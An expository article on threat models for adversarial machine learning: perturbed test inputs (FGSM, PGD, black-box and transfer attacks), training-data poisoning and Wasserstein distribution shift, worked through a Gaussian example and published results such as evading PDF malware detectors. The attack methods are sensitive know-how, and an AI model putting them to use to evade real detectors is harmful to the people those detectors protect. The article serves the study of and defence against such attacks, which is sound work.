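# Threat models for adversarial examples: perturbed test inputs, poisoned training data and Wasserstein distribution shift

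## What a threat model specifies and when each attacker moves

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels or a malicious program rewritten to get past a malware detector. An attacker can also tamper with the model's training data, and theorists study a third adversary, who shifts the whole distribution of test data by a bounded distance. Researchers describe each of these adversaries with a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget, and when the attacker acts. Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, because a model can withstand one attacker and fail badly against another.

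### Training data, test data and standard risk

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixels of an image or the word counts of an email, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, the weights), which a training algorithm sets. The algorithm uses a training set of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $y_i$ is the correct label for $x_i$, and a loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$, which measures how bad the classifier's answer on $x$ is when the correct label is $y$. The simplest loss function is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Most training algorithms look for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation.

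What the developer cares about is the loss on new data. Suppose that every pair, before and after deployment, comes independently from one distribution $P$. The *standard risk* of the model is its expected loss on unaltered test data from $P$:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

Under the 0-1 loss, this is the error rate, which the developer can estimate by running the model on labelled examples held back from training.

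Standard risk describes the deployed model only if future data follow the distribution that produced the training set. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson et al., 2006) calls this assumption stationarity. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, interprets most attacks as deliberate violations of it: the attacker changes the training or test distribution so that the two no longer match. The survey also points out a weakness that remains when the assumption holds. Standard risk is an average, so it can be close to zero even if the model is wrong throughout regions that $P$ rarely reaches, and an attacker can search for those regions.

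### Goal, knowledge, capability and budget

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model by the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that stating the threat model makes a defence's claim of robustness falsifiable. Without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one would, since an attacker with unlimited power always succeeds.

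The attacker's goal can range from causing any error to making the model assign one chosen label to one chosen input. Some errors don't help the attacker. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless program triggers an alarm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts goals by the security property the attacker violates. An integrity attack makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants, an availability attack stops other people from getting useful service, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. Privacy attacks don't have to cause any errors, and the three threat models compared here don't cover them.

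Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters, architecture, training data and any defence the developer has added. A *gray-box* attacker knows only part of this, for instance the architecture but not the parameters. A *black-box* attacker knows little or none of it, and often works by sending queries and studying the answers. Queries reveal more when the model returns a probability for each class than when it returns only the winning label, and *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework for attacks on machine learning, lists these score-based and decision-based attacks separately. An attacker who cannot query the target can still train a substitute model on similar data, find an input that fools the substitute, and try that input on the target. According to Papernot and colleagues, this works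 because many model architectures share a property called transferability, which means that inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that defenders assume the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have used since the 1880s. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every prediction meets these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against black-box attackers with the same powers, but not vice versa.

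Full knowledge means something different for a poisoner, who acts before training has finished. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the parameter values at every training iteration. This attacker can also revise the objective as training proceeds. The assumption is very strong, which suits the paper's aim of proving limits on what any poisoner could do.

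Capability is what the attacker can control or query. The NIST taxonomy lists six entries under capability: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, query access, and a "label limit", which specifies whether a poisoner can also choose the labels of the examples it plants. The budget limits how much the attacker can do with each capability. An attacker with no budget constraint could flip bits in the network's weights, or alter a picture of a cat until it actually shows a dog, and no defence could be expected to help. Similarly, at training time, Papernot and colleagues note that an unbounded poisoner can make the learner adopt any function.

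The three attackers have budgets in different units. For a test-time perturbation, the budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum distance each input may move. For poisoning, it is usually a number or fraction of training examples, sometimes with a further limit on how much each example may change. For a distribution shift, it is a radius around $P$. A budget of 0.1 therefore means something different for each attacker, and the choice of distance matters even for a single attacker. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a defence is claimed to withstand changes of Euclidean length up to 1.5, an attack that changes every pixel by less than 0.1 may be a valuable finding, but it does not break the defence unless its Euclidean length also stays within 1.5. In some domains, a small distance is the wrong constraint. Rewritten malware, for example, can look nothing like the original as long as it still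 does its damage.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, argues that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that rates from different threat models are not directly comparable. For example, a 90% success rate measures a different risk for a planted backdoor than for a sticker on a road sign.

### Three attackers on one timeline

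The life of a simple classifier has four steps. A training set arrives from $P$; a training algorithm turns it into parameters $\theta$; the developer deploys the model and leaves $\theta$ alone; a test input arrives and the model labels it. The poisoner acts between the first step and the second, or during the second. The distribution-shifting attacker acts after $\theta$ exists but before any particular test input does. The test-time attacker waits longest and acts once the input is there. As ordered games, with the developer wanting a low loss and the attacker a high one:

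- Test-time perturbation: the developer fixes $\theta$ → a pair $(x, y)$ arrives from $P$ → the attacker, seeing $\theta$ and $(x, y)$, picks $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ → the loss is $\ell(\theta; x', y)$.
- Poisoning: the developer commits to a training algorithm $A$ → a training set $S$ arrives from $P$ → the attacker changes $S$ to $S'$ within the budget → training gives $\theta = A(S')$ → the loss is $R(\theta)$, on clean test data.
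- Wasserstein shift: the developer fixes $\theta$ → the attacker, seeing $\theta$ and $P$, picks a distribution $Q$ within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$ → a pair $(x, y)$ arrives from $Q$ → the loss is $\ell(\theta; x, y)$.

The Wasserstein distance in the last game is, roughly, the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn $P$ into $Q$.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) presents the first and third games as two versions of one contest between learner and adversary. It calls both adversaries strong because each moves with full knowledge of the model. The games differ in whether the adversary moves before or after the random draw. The test-time attacker moves after it and has the same perturbation limit for every input, so it cannot use less on one input to gain more on another. The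 shifting attacker moves before it and must choose an entire distribution, with a single limit on the overall shift.

Poisoning differs more deeply because it changes what needs protecting. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, a test-time defense protects a finished classifier near a given input, while a training-time defense protects the learning algorithm, which the attacker reaches through its data. The poisoner never changes the final parameters directly and has to anticipate how the altered data will affect training. Checking a candidate change can require training a new model, which is why Papernot and colleagues say that finding good poison takes a lot of computation. The poisoner also doesn't control the test data, so a successful attack makes the model do worse on unaltered inputs.

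In all three games the developer moves first and can plan for the attack. The sensible choice is therefore the minimax one, the $\theta$ or training algorithm with the smallest worst-case loss within the attacker's budget. In the first game, this worst-case loss is the *adversarial risk*, the expected loss when every test input undergoes the most damaging change the budget allows.

Real systems do not always separate training from testing. A spam filter that retrains every week on incoming mail turns this week's test inputs into next week's training data, so one message can be both an evasion attempt and poison. Barreno and colleagues warned early on that this kind of continuous learning makes training attacks easier, and that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to test inputs. Vassilev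 and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

### Where the classification comes from

The division by timing comes from security research in the 2000s, which was concerned mainly with spam and network intrusions. Barreno and colleagues used an intrusion detector as their running example and sorted attacks along three axes. The first separates *causative* attacks, which influence the training data, from *exploratory* attacks, which probe the learner or analyse it offline without influencing training. The second separates integrity attacks, which let an intrusion through, from availability attacks, which cause so many errors that administrators switch the detector off. The third is a spectrum from targeted to indiscriminate attacks. Researchers now call causative attacks poisoning, and today's test-time perturbations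 are exploratory attacks.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, added privacy to the second axis and formulated the scheme as a single game. The defender picks a learning algorithm, and the attacker picks one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for the evaluation data. An exploratory attacker uses only the second procedure, while a causative attacker may coordinate the two. The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 keeps the same basic structure. It classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it has a separate branch for generative models.

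The index of attacks in the NIST taxonomy has no entry for a Wasserstein shift, an idea that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to operations research and statistics. In 1958 Herbert Scarf asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and his answer was to plan for the worst distribution consistent with them. Meanwhile, statisticians including Peter Huber were designing estimators that a few outliers could not ruin. Sets of distributions with given moments turned out to be too broad, since very different distributions can share a mean and variance. In the 2010s researchers turned to neighborhoods around a reference distribution, usually the observed data, with a radius that can shrink as more data come in. The Wasserstein distance is one way to measure that radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic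 Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), an early paper on such neighborhoods, places the minimax form of the problem in the tradition of von Neumann's game theory.

The adversary in this literature usually represents uncertainty. A newsvendor, for example, doesn't know the demand distribution, and planning against an imaginary opponent is a way to be careful. Carlini and colleagues give a similar reason for studying worst cases where no attacker exists. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search for failures may find it.

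### A two-class example

A small example lets us compare the attackers by exact calculation. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Given the label, the input vector $x$ is drawn from the normal distribution $N(y\mu, I)$, which is centred at $y\mu$ and has variance 1 in every direction. The vector $\mu$ has Euclidean length $\|\mu\|_2 = 2$, so the two class centres, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, are 4 apart. The classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$ predicts $+1$ when $x$ is on the same side of the decision boundary as $\mu$, and $-1$ otherwise. The boundary is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to $\mu$, at distance 2 from each centre.

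To find the standard risk under the 0-1 loss, look at the signed distance from a test point to the boundary, $m = y\mu^\top x / \|\mu\|_2$, which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Write $x = y\mu + g$, where $g$ is pure noise with independent standard normal coordinates. Since $y^2 = 1$,

$$m = \|\mu\|_2 + \frac{y\,\mu^\top g}{\|\mu\|_2} = 2 + u,$$

where $u$ is a single standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1). The classifier errs when $u$ falls below $-2$. The probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value $z$ is the function

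$$\Phi(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{z} e^{-t^2/2}\, dt,$$

the area under the bell curve to the left of $z$. It equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, about 0.159 at $z = -1$ and about 0.023 at $z = -2$. The clean error is therefore $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, whatever the number of dimensions.

No classifier can do better on clean data. The optimal rule for this kind of mixture, given in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), reduces to $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$ when the classes are equally likely. By a formula in Mehrabi and colleagues, any other linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x)$ has error $\Phi(-\mu^\top\theta/\|\theta\|_2)$, which grows with the angle between $\theta$ and $\mu$. A developer who does not know $\mu$ can estimate it by averaging $y_i x_i$ over the training set, and with enough clean data the resulting classifier's error gets arbitrarily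 close to 2.3%.

Researchers have used Gaussian mixtures like this one under all three threat models. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies perturbed test inputs, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) studies perturbed training data, and Mehrabi and colleagues study Wasserstein shifts. Images and text have much more complicated distributions than two round clouds, so percentages from the example do not carry over to real classifiers.

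## How test inputs are perturbed after the model is fixed

Against a test-time attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, the adversarial risk of a model is

$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds to $x$ and $\|\delta\|$ is its size. The points within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ form the $\varepsilon$-ball around $x$.

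The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for each input and has the full budget $\varepsilon$ every time. Under the 0-1 loss, the adversarial risk is the probability that a random test input lies within $\varepsilon$ of some point that the model labels differently from $y$. It is never lower than the standard risk, because the attacker can always choose $\delta = 0$.

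The formula compares the model's prediction on $x+\delta$ with the original label $y$. This assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label, which is reasonable when $\varepsilon$ is small but false when it is large.

### Measuring the size of a change

Most work measures the perturbation $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. With an $\ell_2$ budget, an attacker can concentrate the change on a few important pixels. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel separately but lets every pixel change at once. Some papers use the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or $\ell_0$ (the number of coordinates changed).

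Image papers often state an $\ell_\infty$ budget as a fraction such as 8/255. A digital image usually stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which software rescales to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 of these 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If the attacker changes every value by the full 8/255, the change has an $\ell_2$ length of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$.

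Researchers still use this threat model. *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial images, assumes a white-box attacker who targets CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and can perturb each image by at most 3/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm.

### The first reports

Work on evasion began with spam. Researchers showed in 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter, according to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented at a conference in 2013) extended evasion to nonlinear classifiers. The attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill, so that the file looks less malicious with each step. If a step takes the file beyond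 the maximum allowed distance, the attacker moves it back to that limit.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file's structure. Deleting content can break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a set number. The detectors' thresholds produced false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Against a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a hyperplane, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, partly because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which stalled the attack's gradient descent. The attack worked better when it also steered the search towards typical harmless files.

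In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found and named adversarial examples for deep image classifiers. They searched for the perturbation $\delta$ with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm that made a network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They succeeded on every network and image they tried, with changes that were hard to see. Random noise was far less harmful. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero.

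Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the model output it. Adversarial risk instead limits the size of the perturbation to a budget $\varepsilon$ and takes the highest loss possible within that limit. The two are closely related, because an input withstands every attack with budget $\varepsilon$ exactly when the smallest perturbation that causes an error is larger than $\varepsilon$.

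### The fast gradient sign method

The search for the shortest change was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker first approximates the loss near $x$ by a linear function:

$$\ell(\theta; x+\delta, y) \approx \ell(\theta; x, y) + g^\top\delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x\, \ell(\theta; x, y).$$

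The vector $g$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel increases. Computing it takes one pass of backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train networks, except that the attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $g^\top\delta$ is largest when every coordinate moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

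$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The approximate loss then rises by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. Finally, the attacker clips any pixel outside the valid range. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the best step is $\delta = \varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which points along the gradient and raises the approximate loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on pixel values from 0 to 1. A simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. People can still read the digits after changes of this size because the original images are almost purely black and white.

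### Why many small changes add up

FGSM works so well on linear models because of a simple sum. A linear model scores an input by $w^\top x$, where $w$ is a vector of $n$ weights. If the attacker adds $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the score rises by

$$w^\top\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = \varepsilon m n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. No pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$, however many there are, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

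Random noise changes the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel. If a coin flip decides whether each coordinate moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, the typical change in the score is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. When all $n$ weights have magnitude $m$, this equals $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}$, which is smaller than the attacker's effect by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

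Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they are designed to behave nearly linearly to make training easier. The sum above is exact for linear models, but later evidence suggests that it explains at most part of the vulnerability of deep networks. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so under the linear explanation an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different regions, and that networks are significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

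### The two-class example under attack

In the two-class Gaussian example, the classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top x)$ has a clean error of $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 does best by moving every test point straight towards the decision boundary, which reduces its signed distance from $2+u$ to $1.5+u$. The classifier then errs when $u$ is below $-1.5$, so the adversarial risk is $\Phi(-1.5)$, or 6.7%.

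The attack changes the outcome for only 4.4% of inputs, which were classified correctly but lie within 0.5 of the boundary. The classifier already had 2.3% wrong. The remaining 93.3% are too far from the boundary to flip, so the attacker's budget for them has no effect.

The same reasoning works for any linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(\theta^\top x)$ and any norm. The classifier is right when $y\theta^\top x$ is positive, so the attacker wants to reduce this quantity as much as possible:

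$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\theta^\top(x+\delta) = y\theta^\top x - \varepsilon\|\theta\|_*, \qquad \|\theta\|_* = \max_{\|v\|\le 1}\theta^\top v.$$

The quantity $\|\theta\|_*$ is the *dual norm* of $\theta$. For an $\ell_2$ budget it is $\|\theta\|_2$, since the best $v$ points along $\theta$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it is $\|\theta\|_1$, by the sum in the last section. Before the attack, $y\theta^\top x$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu^\top\theta$ and standard deviation $\|\theta\|_2$. An error occurs when it falls below $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_*$, which has probability

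$$R_\varepsilon(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_* - \mu^\top\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right).$$

The two cases are therefore

$$\ell_2:\ \ \Phi\!\left(\varepsilon - \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right), \qquad\qquad \ell_\infty:\ \ \Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\,\frac{\|\theta\|_1}{\|\theta\|_2} - \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right).$$

With $\theta = \mu$, the $\ell_2$ formula gives an error of $\Phi(\varepsilon - 2)$ in any number of dimensions. The $\ell_\infty$ formula also depends on the ratio $\|\theta\|_1/\|\theta\|_2$, which is 1 if $\theta$ has a single nonzero coordinate and $\sqrt{d}$ if all $d$ coordinates have equal size. Suppose $\mu$ spreads its length of 2 evenly over $d$ coordinates, and the attacker may change each one by up to 0.05, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. The clean error is 2.3% for every $d$, but the error under attack is 6.7%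 for $d = 100$, 50% for $d = 1{,}600$ and 99.9% for $d = 10{,}000$. If $\mu$ instead has all its length in one coordinate, the same attacker raises the error only to 2.6%.

The dual norm also explains how the attack in the PDF experiment chose keywords. A limit on the total number of added keywords is an $\ell_1$ budget, whose dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the best attack on a linear classifier uses the whole budget on one feature. Biggio and colleagues observed almost this behavior in their attack, which kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until its count reached a cap they had set, and then moved on to the next.

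### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss the worst point in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many short steps instead, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an $\ell_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point $x^0$ in the $\varepsilon$-ball around the original input $x$.
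2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the ball: reset any coordinate more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest allowed value, and clip pixels to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times. If there is computing time left, restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

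As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta; x^t, y))\big).$$

The word "descent" is confusing here, because the attack climbs the loss (which amounts to descending its negative).

Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist such perturbations. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, and each PGD step changed it by 2. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have overestimated accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

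An attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, since it may miss a worse point elsewhere in the ball. To see how likely this is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much worse points than PGD does. The experiments make this conjecture reasonable but don't prove it, and isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

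### Attacks without access to the gradient

Many real attackers can't compute gradients because they don't have the model's weights. Their method depends on whether the system returns scores or only labels. Deployed malware detectors often convert the score to a label, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the score. This takes about 3,000 queries per gradient for a CIFAR-10 image, so practical attackers often try several random changes and keep the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers such an attacker, who uses the same strategy as a gradient-based attack but picks candidate changes at random. When the system returns only labels, most small changes reveal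 nothing because the label stays the same. The attacker can instead start from an input the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the desired input, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they use only interfaces open to ordinary users. But queries take time and can expose the attacker. Some defenders keep a history of queries and reject new ones that closely resemble earlier ones, although *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that these defences are still inadequate. Query counts also don't capture all of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, described by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of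 the top four to submit its solutions. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, add that evaluations should count the time an attack takes to run on the attacker's own computer.

A transfer attack uses a substitute model and can avoid querying the target altogether, but it requires suitable training data and may not succeed. In the PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 files that the target had labelled, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Results varied much more when Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial digits between six MNIST classifiers, with error rates on the receiving model ranging from 2% to 87%.

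The attack is much more effective when the substitute closely resembles the target. For the CIFAR-10 network above, 7-step PGD with full access reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. When Mądry and colleagues instead computed the perturbations on an independently trained copy that had received the same robust training, the target's accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had received only ordinary training, as it would if the attacker didn't know about the defence.

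### Do norm balls describe real attackers?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that defence papers had mostly studied a setting that no real attacker faces. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a random input and could only change it within a small norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind, while someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

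They also pointed out that an attacker who can choose the input may not need to perturb anything. In their test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers adversarial risk but raises clean error makes this attack easier. To demonstrate, they took an MNIST model by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had broken within its $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, and drew lines across the digits at random positions and angles. The digits remained readable, and the attack needed a median of 6 queries to cause an error.

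Later evidence from industry supports this. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include practitioners from Meta and Norton, studied deployed systems such as Facebook's spam detector and a commercial phishing detector. They found no evidence of attackers using gradients, and simple tricks known for decades still got phishing pages past the detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malicious intent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that, in network intrusion detection, outsiders have neither a deployed model's gradients nor an interface for querying it.

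This evidence is fairly convincing for spam and phishing, where simple methods work and attackers have little reason to develop better ones. It gives weaker support for a general claim, because failing to find gradient-based attacks doesn't show that there are none. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. Attackers may also change their methods if defenders block the simple ones.

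The main reply is that norm balls provide a minimal test. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that no change within the ball affects the right answer, a robust model should give the same answer throughout the ball, whether or not any attacker would stay inside it. Goodfellow and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2014, when they wrote that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the camera or file format. The ball also lets researchers label millions of new inputs automatically by copying the label of a nearby example.

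Goodfellow, also a co-author of the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of it there. He argued that errors on random test data are a poor guide to security, because security also depends on whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and reuse it against other models. How much clean accuracy to give up then depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison he cited, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed threat model were present at least 7.1% of the time.

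The minimal-test argument seems right, since a model that fails within a small ball will also fail against any attacker with the same knowledge and more freedom. But a model that passes may still fail outside the ball, as the experiment with random lines shows. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) calls $\ell_\infty$-bounded PGD "the field-standard threat model and a conservative safety baseline". This threat model is conservative about what the attacker knows, since it grants full access to the model, but not about what the attacker can do to the input.

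### Where the ball fails

Norm balls fit images best, because pixel values vary almost continuously and each can change independently. Text lacks this structure, and inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete paraphrase can preserve it. Gradient methods also pass through points that correspond to no real text or file, so Biggio and colleagues suggested moving at each step to whichever valid neighbour best matches the gradient. Network traffic features depend on one another. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) limits the attacker's proposed change to $\varepsilon$ and then adjusts the other features to keep the record consistent. Some of those features end up moving by more than $\varepsilon$.

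When an attacker changes a physical object, the camera determines the resulting pixels. A sticker on a sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, while a change in viewing angle alters nearly all of them. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a large change in any of the usual norms, though people barely notice it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes replacing the norm ball with models of natural variation, such as lighting and weather. These models can produce changes that people plainly see.

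The ball can also be too large, so that it contains inputs whose correct label is no longer $y$. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$ on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. Similarly, in the two-class example, an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 lets the attacker move the centre of either class onto the decision boundary, and the formula gives an error of $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. With a larger budget, the attacker can move a typical $+1$ input to where most inputs are $-1$, and the formula still counts the answer $-1$ as a mistake.

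## Defending against perturbed test inputs, and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training uses attacks such as PGD to make a network more robust. But an attack gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk. A proof can give an upper bound, and *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) calls methods that rely on such proofs certified defences.

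### Adversarial training

Instead of the average loss on unaltered examples, Mądry and colleagues minimised the adversarial risk:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples in 2014, but a network can learn to resist a one-step attack and still fail against a longer one. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem, and training repeats these steps:

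1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each example to find a perturbation $\delta_i$ with a high loss.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at $x_i + \delta_i$ with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step downhill.
4. Take the next batch and attack the updated network afresh.

Step 3 treats $\delta_i$ as a constant, although the best perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and $\delta_i$ is a global maximiser. Neither condition holds exactly for most networks, since many have kinks and PGD may stop at a local maximum. The theorem therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

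Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify clean images. A robust decision boundary has to avoid a whole ball around each example, which can require a more complicated shape.

Running the attack during training takes a lot of compute. With the usual ten PGD steps, one training step on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra compute as an obstacle to training larger models.

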